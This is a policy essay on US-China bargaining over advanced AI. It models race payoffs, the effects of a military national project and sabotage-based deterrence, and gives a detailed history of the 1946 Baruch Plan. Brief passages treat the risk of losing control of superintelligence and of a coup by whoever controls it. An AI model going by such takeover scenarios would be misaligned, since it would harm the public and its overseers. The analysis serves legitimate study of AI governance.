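An AI race has a similar structure, with the risk of disaster taking the place of the losses from war. Suppose winning alone is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. A race has a 0.2 chance of ending in disaster, which is worth 0 to both countries. A deal avoids the disaster and is worth 95 in total, because inspections and delays use up 5. If the leader has a 0.6 chance of winning a disaster-free race, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 to the leader and 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32 to its rival. Both will accept a deal only if it gives them at least that much,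 so the leader's share must be between 48 and 95 − 32 = 63.

| Leader's chance of winning a disaster-free race | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the rival | Leader's share in a deal | Rival's share in a deal | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 55 | 40 to 55 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 32 | 48 to 63 | 32 to 47 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 8 | 72 to 87 | 8 to 23 | 15 |

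Racing is always worth 80 in total and a deal is worth 95, so a deal always adds 15. A larger lead therefore doesn't make an acceptable deal any more likely to exist, but it does reduce what the rival can expect to get. At 0.5, the two countries might plausibly own or run something together. At 0.9, the rival's share looks more like Aschenbrenner's offer to the outer countries, which would get some of the benefits but no part in running the project.

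Fear of cheating can make a deal impossible. Each country will want compensation for the risk that the other secretly carries on, and secrecy makes that risk harder to judge. If each needs an extra 8, they need 16 between them but only 15 is available, so no deal is possible whatever the size of the lead. A government that wanted a deal would then do better to improve inspection than to extend its lead.

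### What the leader gains by waiting

A lead can also delay a deal. Suppose the leader's chance is 0.6 now and it expects this to rise to 0.9. The most it can get from a deal today is 63, while the least it would accept later is 72, so it gains by waiting even though a good deal is available now.

The rival can also calculate that it would get at least 32 by racing today but might have to settle for 8 later. Fearon argues that declining states sometimes start wars because they fear the peace they would have to accept once the other side had grown stronger. German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. A Chinese government in this position would have good reason to speed up, steal models or interfere with chip supplies before the American project was finished. Washington could promise generous terms for later, but Beijing would have no way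 to enforce that promise.

The rise from 0.6 to 0.9 needs explaining, though. A war fought today can settle a dispute before the balance of power shifts, but an AI race lasts for years. If both countries could foresee the leader pulling ahead, its chance would already be close to 0.9, and they could agree today on the terms in the table's last row. Waiting makes most sense when the rival doesn't believe the forecast and the leader has to prove it by building its advantage.

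Waiting is also dangerous if development continues during the wait. If waiting adds a separate 12.5 percent chance of disaster, the later 72 is worth 63 today, the same as the best deal available now. Any greater risk makes waiting a mistake unless the leader expects to get more than 72. For the two countries together, any added risk makes waiting a loss, because waiting only moves value from the rival to the leader.

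American officials think this leverage is already working. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May Bessent called keeping the US lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails. But he was guessing at Beijing's motives. Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed major weaknesses in software, and Beijing may have been interested because of that danger. The lead also seems to have made Washington less willing to accept limits. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

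### Where the model fails

The example assumes that both countries agree on the odds. If the leader thinks its chance is 0.9 and the rival thinks it is 0.6, the leader demands at least 72 and the rival at least 32, for a total of 104, which is more than the deal is worth. With these numbers, a disagreement of about 19 percentage points would rule out a deal. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and made no real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his side's chances were even, but Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing its plans. An American project with a secret lead could have the same problem.

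The risk of disaster also stays at 0.2 however large the lead is, which contradicts the argument about time. If a longer lead let the winner be more careful and cut the risk to 0.1, racing would be worth 90 in all and the room for a deal would shrink to 5. At a risk of 0.05, there would be no room left. So the two arguments for strength partly work against each other, because the more a lead reduces the risk, the less either country gains from a deal. If Davidson and Hadshar are right that a single project would intensify the race, the risk could rise instead. At 0.3, the room for a deal would grow to 25.

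Fearon's result also requires that the countries don't like gambling and that they can divide what they are bargaining over. Both assumptions are plausible. Only a reckless government would prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a guaranteed half, and countries could divide the benefits of AI through money, access or shares. But some ways of sharing would change the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Access to the best chips or models could similarly strengthen a rival's position in the next negotiation.

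A deal to share must also hold after one side has won. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, however, it no longer has any incentive to share. In the example, a winner that has already avoided disaster holds 100 and would gain nothing by accepting part of 95 instead. This is a serious problem for any plan that delays the offer until victory is clear, and even an early deal would need some way to bind the winner.

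A larger lead might make a deal possible by making it acceptable at home. Suppose Congress would reject any deal that left the United States with less than 70. There could be no agreement at 0.6, where the United States can get at most 63, but there could be one at 0.9. This holds only if Congress doesn't raise its demands as the lead grows.

### A rival that stops racing

A better argument for strength is that a rival that is certain to lose may give up. Fudenberg and Koh cite older economic research on how competitors can become discouraged when they fall behind. Their own model leaves out any direct cost of development, so the follower has little reason to quit, but data centres and chips are expensive. Suppose racing costs the rival 10. At 0.6 it would spend 10 to gain 32, so racing is still worthwhile. At 0.9 it would spend 10 to gain 8, so it should stop. The leader could then slow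 down without fear of losing, and the world might avoid a dangerous race without any treaty.

This depends on how bad it would be to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which countries race to AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off, because coming second would be worse still. Suppose Beijing thought that losing would threaten the regime, and put both defeat and disaster at minus 50 instead of 0. Its 8 percent chance of winning would then raise its expected payoff by 12 compared with certain defeat. Racing itself would lower that payoff by 10, so Beijing would still race, expecting to finish at minus 48 rather than minus 50. Promises about the regime's survival, like Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference, might change this calculation, but only if Beijing believed them.

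Chinese companies are still building frontier models despite being several months behind. That isn't strong evidence against the reply, which concerns a much larger and more certain lead. But if China did drop out, the United States would have less reason to share. Suppose that, without a rival, the leader could cut the risk of disaster to 0.05. Going on alone would then be worth 95 to it, as much as the whole deal.

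## How could military control and secrecy block a later deal?

In the bargaining example, a national project improves the odds of winning. Critics think a project under military control would also change how Beijing interprets American intentions and give powerful people in Washington reasons to avoid a deal. No country openly runs a national AGI project yet, so most of the evidence comes from past arms races or from China's reactions to private American companies.

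### A rival copies the project

If Chinese leaders believed an American project was a bid for dominance, they would have good reason to start their own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the prospect of dominance could set off an intense security dilemma. Two governments can also easily disagree about who is ahead in AI. They can count each other's planes and missiles, but tests of what an AI model can do are imprecise and often wrong.

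Some strategists share Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrents, because it might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

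The Cairo Review lists five conditions that might lead Beijing to take much firmer control of its AI companies. Perhaps the most important is evidence that American or allied labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's. A private American company could provide that evidence as easily as a government project could.

To some extent, China has already begun to guard its AI more closely. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits on advanced models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. It says worry about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made the authorities keener to protect Chinese ones. American pressure on Chinese developers has also grown without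 the US nationalizing its AI companies. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, the US government and American AI companies are clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

Beijing may also see little difference between the companies and the state. The Cairo Review reports that a former director of the National Security Agency was on OpenAI's board and that the agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A takeover might only confirm what Chinese officials already believed.

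This is a good reply to the claim that nationalization would start a race, but a weaker reply to the claim that it would make a race harder to end. A Chinese official who wants restraint can still point out that Anthropic fought the Pentagon in public over military use of its models. After a takeover, the official could no longer make that argument.

### Is China already racing?

An American project would do the most damage to a later deal if China had so far held back from racing. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the two countries are racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is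 "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Their paper dates from October 2026, but the point about secrecy and controls already looks weak. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), in The New Indian Express, reports that China introduced exit bans in September on people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security. In *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控*, for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, 吳 (2026) cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources as saying that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for a short holiday abroad. China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists and key university researchers,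 and it now treats some employees of private AI companies in much the same way.

In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

State money has spread too. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a technology sector that thrives on state-backed investment. According to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, some of China's most powerful state institutions joined a funding round of nearly $16 billion for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company.

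Other evidence makes a secret dash for superintelligence look less likely. Days after Beijing proposed the export controls, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration they needed to release models openly and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews reports that the controls would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites and apps. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is making clear it can stop the outflow of models but isn't doing so. A government that saw these models as the core of a weapons programme would be unlikely to let foreigners download them, although it might keep better ones at home.

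Ownership does not settle the matter either. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tightened his hold on the company in a June funding round and repeatedly told investors that he was still committed to AGI. At least one Chinese lab is therefore trying to build AGI, but the ambition seems to be its founder's. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American labs already work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

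The Chinese state is clearly tightening its control of AI, but it could be doing so to protect an industry or to stop leaks, and neither motive requires a race to superintelligence. Some of the tightening began too early to be a response to Mythos, which Anthropic revealed in April. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, dates the travel limits on staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to the start of the year. It says officials grew more worried after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later made Meta undo. China would probably have imposed some of these controls whatever Washington did with its own labs.

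### Classification hides reassuring facts

An American project that slowed down to work on safety would reassure Beijing only if Beijing could verify the slowdown, and classification would make that harder.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that they put its security at risk. This is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence development would meet them much better, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nothing depends on it. They also suggest training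 frontier models at different sites from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing power.

A military project would make that separation difficult. The armed forces would probably want the best models close to their classified data. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its operators have paused a training run. Some useful information is already becoming secret while the labs are still private. The Cairo Review says an American executive order from June 2026 lets companies give the government early access to their models for 30 days of classified testing.

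Governments can lift secrecy selectively, though. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post introducing a paper on national strategy, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report whether it complies with an agreement, while revealing almost nothing else. The technology still needs work, and both countries would have to trust the inspecting AI. Governments declassified much of their fusion research in the 1950s, but officials may need a change in the law first, as they did after the United States restricted atomic information in 1946. A rival will discount whatever a government chooses to show it, so selective openness would work best if the rival could help choose what to inspect.

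### Scientists lose contact

Safety researchers in both countries could help each other without sharing their most powerful models. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make such cooperation much harder. They want to bring more Chinese experts into international meetings on AI safety, partly because joint research would make it more likely that whoever first builds superintelligence will know how to control it.

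A classified American project would cut off some of these contacts through its hiring. Hendrycks points out that many researchers at American labs have backgrounds and family in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. The project would lose their skills, along with the people most likely to know their Chinese counterparts. Researchers who did get clearances would have to be careful about what they discussed abroad. China's travel restrictions would also limit contact, since a Chinese engineer who needs permission to go on holiday will probably attend fewer foreign conferences.

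Governments can still share useful knowledge when their scientists can't cross borders. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish methods that prevent this. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method for controlling AI may also help developers make it more useful, and officials who thought it would do so would want to keep it secret.

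### A project that is hard to stop

A large national project would employ agencies, contractors and their staff, and bring money to the districts of legislators who voted for it. All of them could lose from an agreement that limited the work. Rendall and colleagues say much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat already comes from the technology industry. They compare this with past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign dangers because they had privileged information and stood to gain from a competitive policy.

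Private companies lobby too, so nationalization wouldn't obviously make this worse. Buying the companies outright would at least remove the shareholders who profit from a race. But The Cairo Review predicts something closer to the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and mutual dependence between the companies and the state. That arrangement would keep the corporate lobby and add a government one. Classification would help both lobbies, because outsiders couldn't check their claims about how close China was. This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from other industries.

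The project's stated purpose could also be an obstacle, since a government that had set out to beat China would find it awkward to share the results. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials could accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

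A deal with China is already politically difficult, even without a national project. The Cairo Review calls any proposal to share something like a defensive version of Mythos with China "politically radioactive". But the Treasury secretary's role in the 2026 talks with China suggests that Washington wants to present them as bargaining from an advantage, and a president with a successful project might similarly present a deal as the reward for winning. This would work better for an agreement on limits than for joint control, which would require the United States to give up some of what it had won.

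### Why a project might provoke an attack

A rival that expects to lose could also try to stop the project by force. Katzke, who also co-wrote *Soft Nationalization*, and Futerman base their argument on this danger. They accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race and try to show that those assumptions imply that racing is a mistake.

The case for racing depends most on the assumption that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a sudden leap in capability, since with slower progress other countries could keep up or intervene in time. The system would also have to defeat rival countries' nuclear deterrents. The case for racing also assumes that governments understand all this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.

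If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping the war would stay limited. As evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak support, because players risk much less than real governments do.

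An American project would have to keep out Chinese spies to preserve the United States' lead. But if it succeeded, China would have more reason to attack, and moving everything to one heavily guarded site would give China a single target.

Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways around this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's data centres, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither country had time for safety.

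Even without a war, the leap in capability that made superintelligence militarily decisive would leave its builders little time to learn to control it. If they did keep control, whoever ran the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, and could use it to mount a coup against the democracy the project was meant to defend.

### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only for fear that the other will. The paper illustrates this with the following payoffs, with the American one first. (It prints the two unequal outcomes the other way round, apparently giving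 the second player's payoff first.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. On average, holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, even fairly poor inspections could support an agreement, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification needn't be perfect.

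In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. This example leaves out the risks of war and of a coup, which Katzke and Futerman think are serious. If these brought the total risk of building to 30 percent, the United States would need to be only 70 percent sure, which is still far more trust than the table requires.

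The result depends on how dangerous leaders think winning would be. If American leaders thought they could control superintelligence safely, they might value winning alone at 12 instead of 2. They would then race even if they were certain China would hold back. A national project could push them towards that view, since the people running it would presumably believe they could control what they were building.

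### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, also expect rivals to interfere, but they hope the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence mainly because rival states would sabotage it. The project's data centres would be easy to find and hit, and protecting them from a superpower would be very expensive. Guarding its secrets would also take time and money away from competing. Hendrycks said in an interview with Lawfare that neither the United States nor its rival could assume it would have a substantial lead.

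Their alternative is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. No state would try to dominate through AI, because it would know that others would disable its project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with physical attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already close to this situation but that states would have to work to keep it stable. They say governments should make clear in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

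The threat of sabotage might then help produce an agreement on limits between countries that still distrust each other. States could use the threat to demand inspections of each other's projects, and might eventually build off-switches that they control jointly.

Critics doubt that the threat would be reliable enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the system works only if the people who matter already believe in it, and that there is always someone who hasn't heard of it. They also expect the system to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a state needs to build dangerous AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that governments would need clear limits they could monitor, and the ability and will to act when a rival crossed one. Security would have to keep out terrorists and criminals while still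 letting other governments see inside and cause damage.

Readers of Hendrycks's post made more practical objections. One argued that cyberattacks could not reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there were dozens of large data-centre sites. Another expected any serious contender to put its computers deep underground and disconnect them from outside networks. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the AI inside was still catching up or had begun to improve itself.

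Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them risking war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. An attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop a shift in the balance of power. Military control could also make an attack more likely, because a secret defence site looks less harmless than a company's data centre.

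Leaving the labs as they are is also dangerous. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States, and that the labs are vulnerable to sabotage as well as spying. If that is true, the need for better security is an obvious reason for the government to step in. But Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that the same leaks may help keep China from feeling desperate. Hendrycks recommends putting security against terrorists and insiders ahead of keeping out other superpowers. A government that had taken over the labs because of Chinese spies would find that advice very hard to follow.

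## What did the Baruch Plan offer, and why did it fail?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government controlled the whole enterprise that made them. That June, in the Baruch Plan, it offered to transfer this enterprise in stages to an international authority. No other state with a monopoly on a decisive weapon has formally made such an offer, so the plan is the closest thing there is to a test of taking national control first and sharing it later. Diplomats argued about it for more than two years and agreed on almost nothing.

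The United States presented the Baruch Plan to an existing United Nations commission on atomic energy. Leneice Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study written for the US Congress, traces the commission to a proposal by the United States, Britain and Canada in November 1945. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. At Soviet insistence, the commission answered to the UN Security Council on security matters, where each of the five permanent members had a veto.

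### An authority that would own the dangerous work

Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. According to the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the committee was to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government", so it started from American security. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, did most of the drafting. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Their plan came out in March 1946 and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

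The board thought the obvious kind of treaty would fail, in which each country would develop atomic energy for itself, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors. According to Wu, the board reasoned that a country that wants electricity from uranium goes through most of the same steps as a country that wants bombs, so inspectors would have to watch every step from the mine onwards and judge at each one what the government intended. They would need to understand the science as well as the people they were watching did, but good scientists would not want to work as police. Large numbers of foreign inspectors would also cause resentment, which the board expected to be as strong in the United States as anywhere else. And any country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a reason to start cheating first.

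The board proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments altogether. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do the research on explosives. Since only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any national uranium mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove intent. Mining is also an early step in making a bomb, so other countries would have time to react. The Authority would be hard to outwit because it would do the leading research itself, and that work would attract scientists whom an inspectorate could not.

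The board even planned for the Authority's collapse. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for AI, explains that the Authority would have spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would come out far ahead. This joint control went much further than anything Aschenbrenner or Amodei would offer China.

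Part of the plan depended on unproven technology. Countries would have kept "safe" activities such as power stations, which would run on "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel mixed with something meant to make it useless for bombs and hard to purify. Other scientists doubted this as soon as the report came out, and Wu found that a quarter of a century later nobody had still demonstrated it. Secrecy was also an obstacle. The report would have kept thorium out of nuclear reactors but didn't say why, because it was still secret that a reactor could turn thorium into fissionable material.

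The report was also vague about what the United States would do. It had the Americans hand over their bombs at the end of the process, but it set no date for the factories to stop making them and did not say whether the UN would destroy or keep the existing ones. Baruch inherited most of this order of steps, in which the Americans would disarm last, though critics usually blame him for it.

### What Baruch changed

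President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Before the Senate confirmed him, Baruch promised in writing that the United States would not disclose anything without safeguards or sign anything without the consent of Congress. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. The members of Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board declined to continue under him, partly so that they would be free to criticise him.

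Baruch spoke to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would still manage every dangerous plant and have the sole right to research atomic explosives, but it would have looser control over the mines. Mining executives had lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and the mining engineer on his team doubted that it was practical. Baruch therefore gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium, and let the exact arrangement depend on local conditions.

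Baruch's main addition to the Acheson–Lilienthal report was punishment. An article by Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report had relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the agreement, with no immediate penalties. Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, a permanent member of the Security Council could veto any such penalty, even one against itself. Baruch would not accept this: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

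Baruch said that once a control system was working and the punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and make sure the Authority had full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. All of this was subject to American constitutional processes, so Congress could still refuse. He left the stages in between to be set out in the Authority's charter.

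### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. The table compares the two.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Controls and punishments first, in stages; the United States then stops making bombs and disposes of its stockpile | A ban on making or using bombs first, with existing ones destroyed within three months; controls afterwards |
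| Inspection | Free access for the Authority's staff, and a survey of the world's uranium and thorium | No system specified; a committee would study how to check compliance |
| Veto | None over the punishment of violators | Kept for all atomic matters |
| Ownership | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants, controls raw materials and licenses other activities | Countries keep their own mines and plants |
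| Punishment | International penalties fixed in the treaty | Each country passes its own laws against violators, and a committee studies sanctions |

Baruch offered joint control, while Gromyko offered something closer to a limits agreement, without the checks that make limits believable. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who thought Gromyko's proposal was "no plan at all", only a few principles and two committees.

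Each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and factories, and would have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was. If Gromyko's plan had collapsed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs, although it would have known how to make more. The Soviet Union would have given up nothing it already had, and could have kept working on a bomb in secret. A government that expected the other to cheat had good reason to refuse either proposal.

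### From the 1946 vote to the 1948 veto

In July, Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. The commission turned to its scientific committee, which reported in October that it had found no technical reason why control should be impossible. The committee's Soviet member called its information "limited and incomplete", which was fair because most of it came from two published American reports.

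According to Wu, who works from the UN's own reports, the plan came to a vote in the UN Atomic Energy Commission in December 1946. Ten members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission sent the report to the Security Council on 31 December. Everyone knew that the Soviet Union could block it there, so the abstention had much the same effect as a veto. Baruch and his team then resigned, and a history by the US Energy Department, OSTI's *international control*, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. Some accounts differ on where the vote took place. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, and encyclopedia articles sometimes say that the Soviet Union vetoed the plan there.

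The talks continued anyway, and in March 1947 the Security Council sent the matter back to the commission, which rejected twelve Soviet amendments. In its second report, in September, the commission tried to address the fear that the Authority could favour one side. The treaty would specify how to distribute plants and stockpiles among countries, and the Authority would hold its materials in trust for all the members. Ten members approved that report as well, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, never took it up.

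In May 1948 the UN Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged in its third report that the talks had reached an impasse. The Soviet veto came only that summer, against a resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding.

The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet instructions from November 1948 that show how little had changed. The delegation was to treat a proposed system of production quotas as useless unless it came with a ban on atomic weapons. The General Assembly suspended the talks a year later, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

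### Terms that protected the American monopoly

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, said at the UN in October 1946 that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, and *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Both had obvious reasons to criticize the plan, so an American critic is a better witness. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

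The speech partly supports Wallace, because Baruch listed a survey of uranium and thorium among the Authority's earliest tasks and put American disarmament last. But the survey would have covered the whole world, and the Americans had something to lose from it too. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was secretly trying to corner the uranium supply with British help, and claimed in December 1945 that their joint trust controlled 97 percent of world output. Baruch had also left the order of the stages open to negotiation, so Soviet diplomats could have bargained for a fairer one if they had wanted it.

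Another problem was who would control the Authority. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international body in practice. There was some support for his view, since the Soviet Union repeatedly lost votes by wide margins. Without a veto, it would have had to accept the decisions of a majority that nearly always sided with Washington.

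These terms are roughly what the earlier bargaining example would predict. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and Baruch's terms left most of the early risk with the weaker side.

### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

Joseph Stalin launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. If he was determined to finish it, the details of the American offer made no difference.

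Stalin's cables with Molotov show that both men followed the talks closely and edited Soviet proposals line by line. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly, so he needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians generally agree, and that Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race, which he thought he could survive by catching up or by relying on his army.

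This is probably the strongest of the explanations, because Stalin's decision came first and he never reversed it. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin might therefore have refused any offer, or he might have refused because he never expected a real one. The United States did not make an offer good enough to show which was true.

The timing gives critics of national projects some support. The bombing of Hiroshima had sped up Soviet work on a bomb before the United States had a proposal, so the American offer went to a rival that was already racing. However, the Soviet Union was reacting to a weapon that had just destroyed two cities, a much stronger provocation than a government takeover of AI laboratories.

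### Soviet refusal of inspection

Gromyko said in July 1946 that the inspection Baruch wanted was incompatible with national sovereignty. He was harsher about international ownership, which he later called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". In line with his objection to inspection, the Soviet Union let in almost no foreigners except diplomats and communists between 1946 and 1954. Adam Ulam, a historian quoted by Wu, thought the government was mainly hiding how weak the war had left the country.

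The Soviets also had reason to worry that inspectors might find targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe list American generals who favoured using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

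The American drafters had foreseen part of this problem. When one of Baruch's advisers said he preferred inspection to ownership, Acheson told him the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Ownership was meant to reduce the need for inspectors. But an Authority that ran mines and factories would have brought foreigners into the Soviet Union permanently, which was little better for a government that feared being watched.

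Stalin's cables show that Soviet opposition to inspection was not absolute, at least on paper. In October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject checking altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov suggested proposing permanent control with "special inspection bodies", and Stalin approved two days later.

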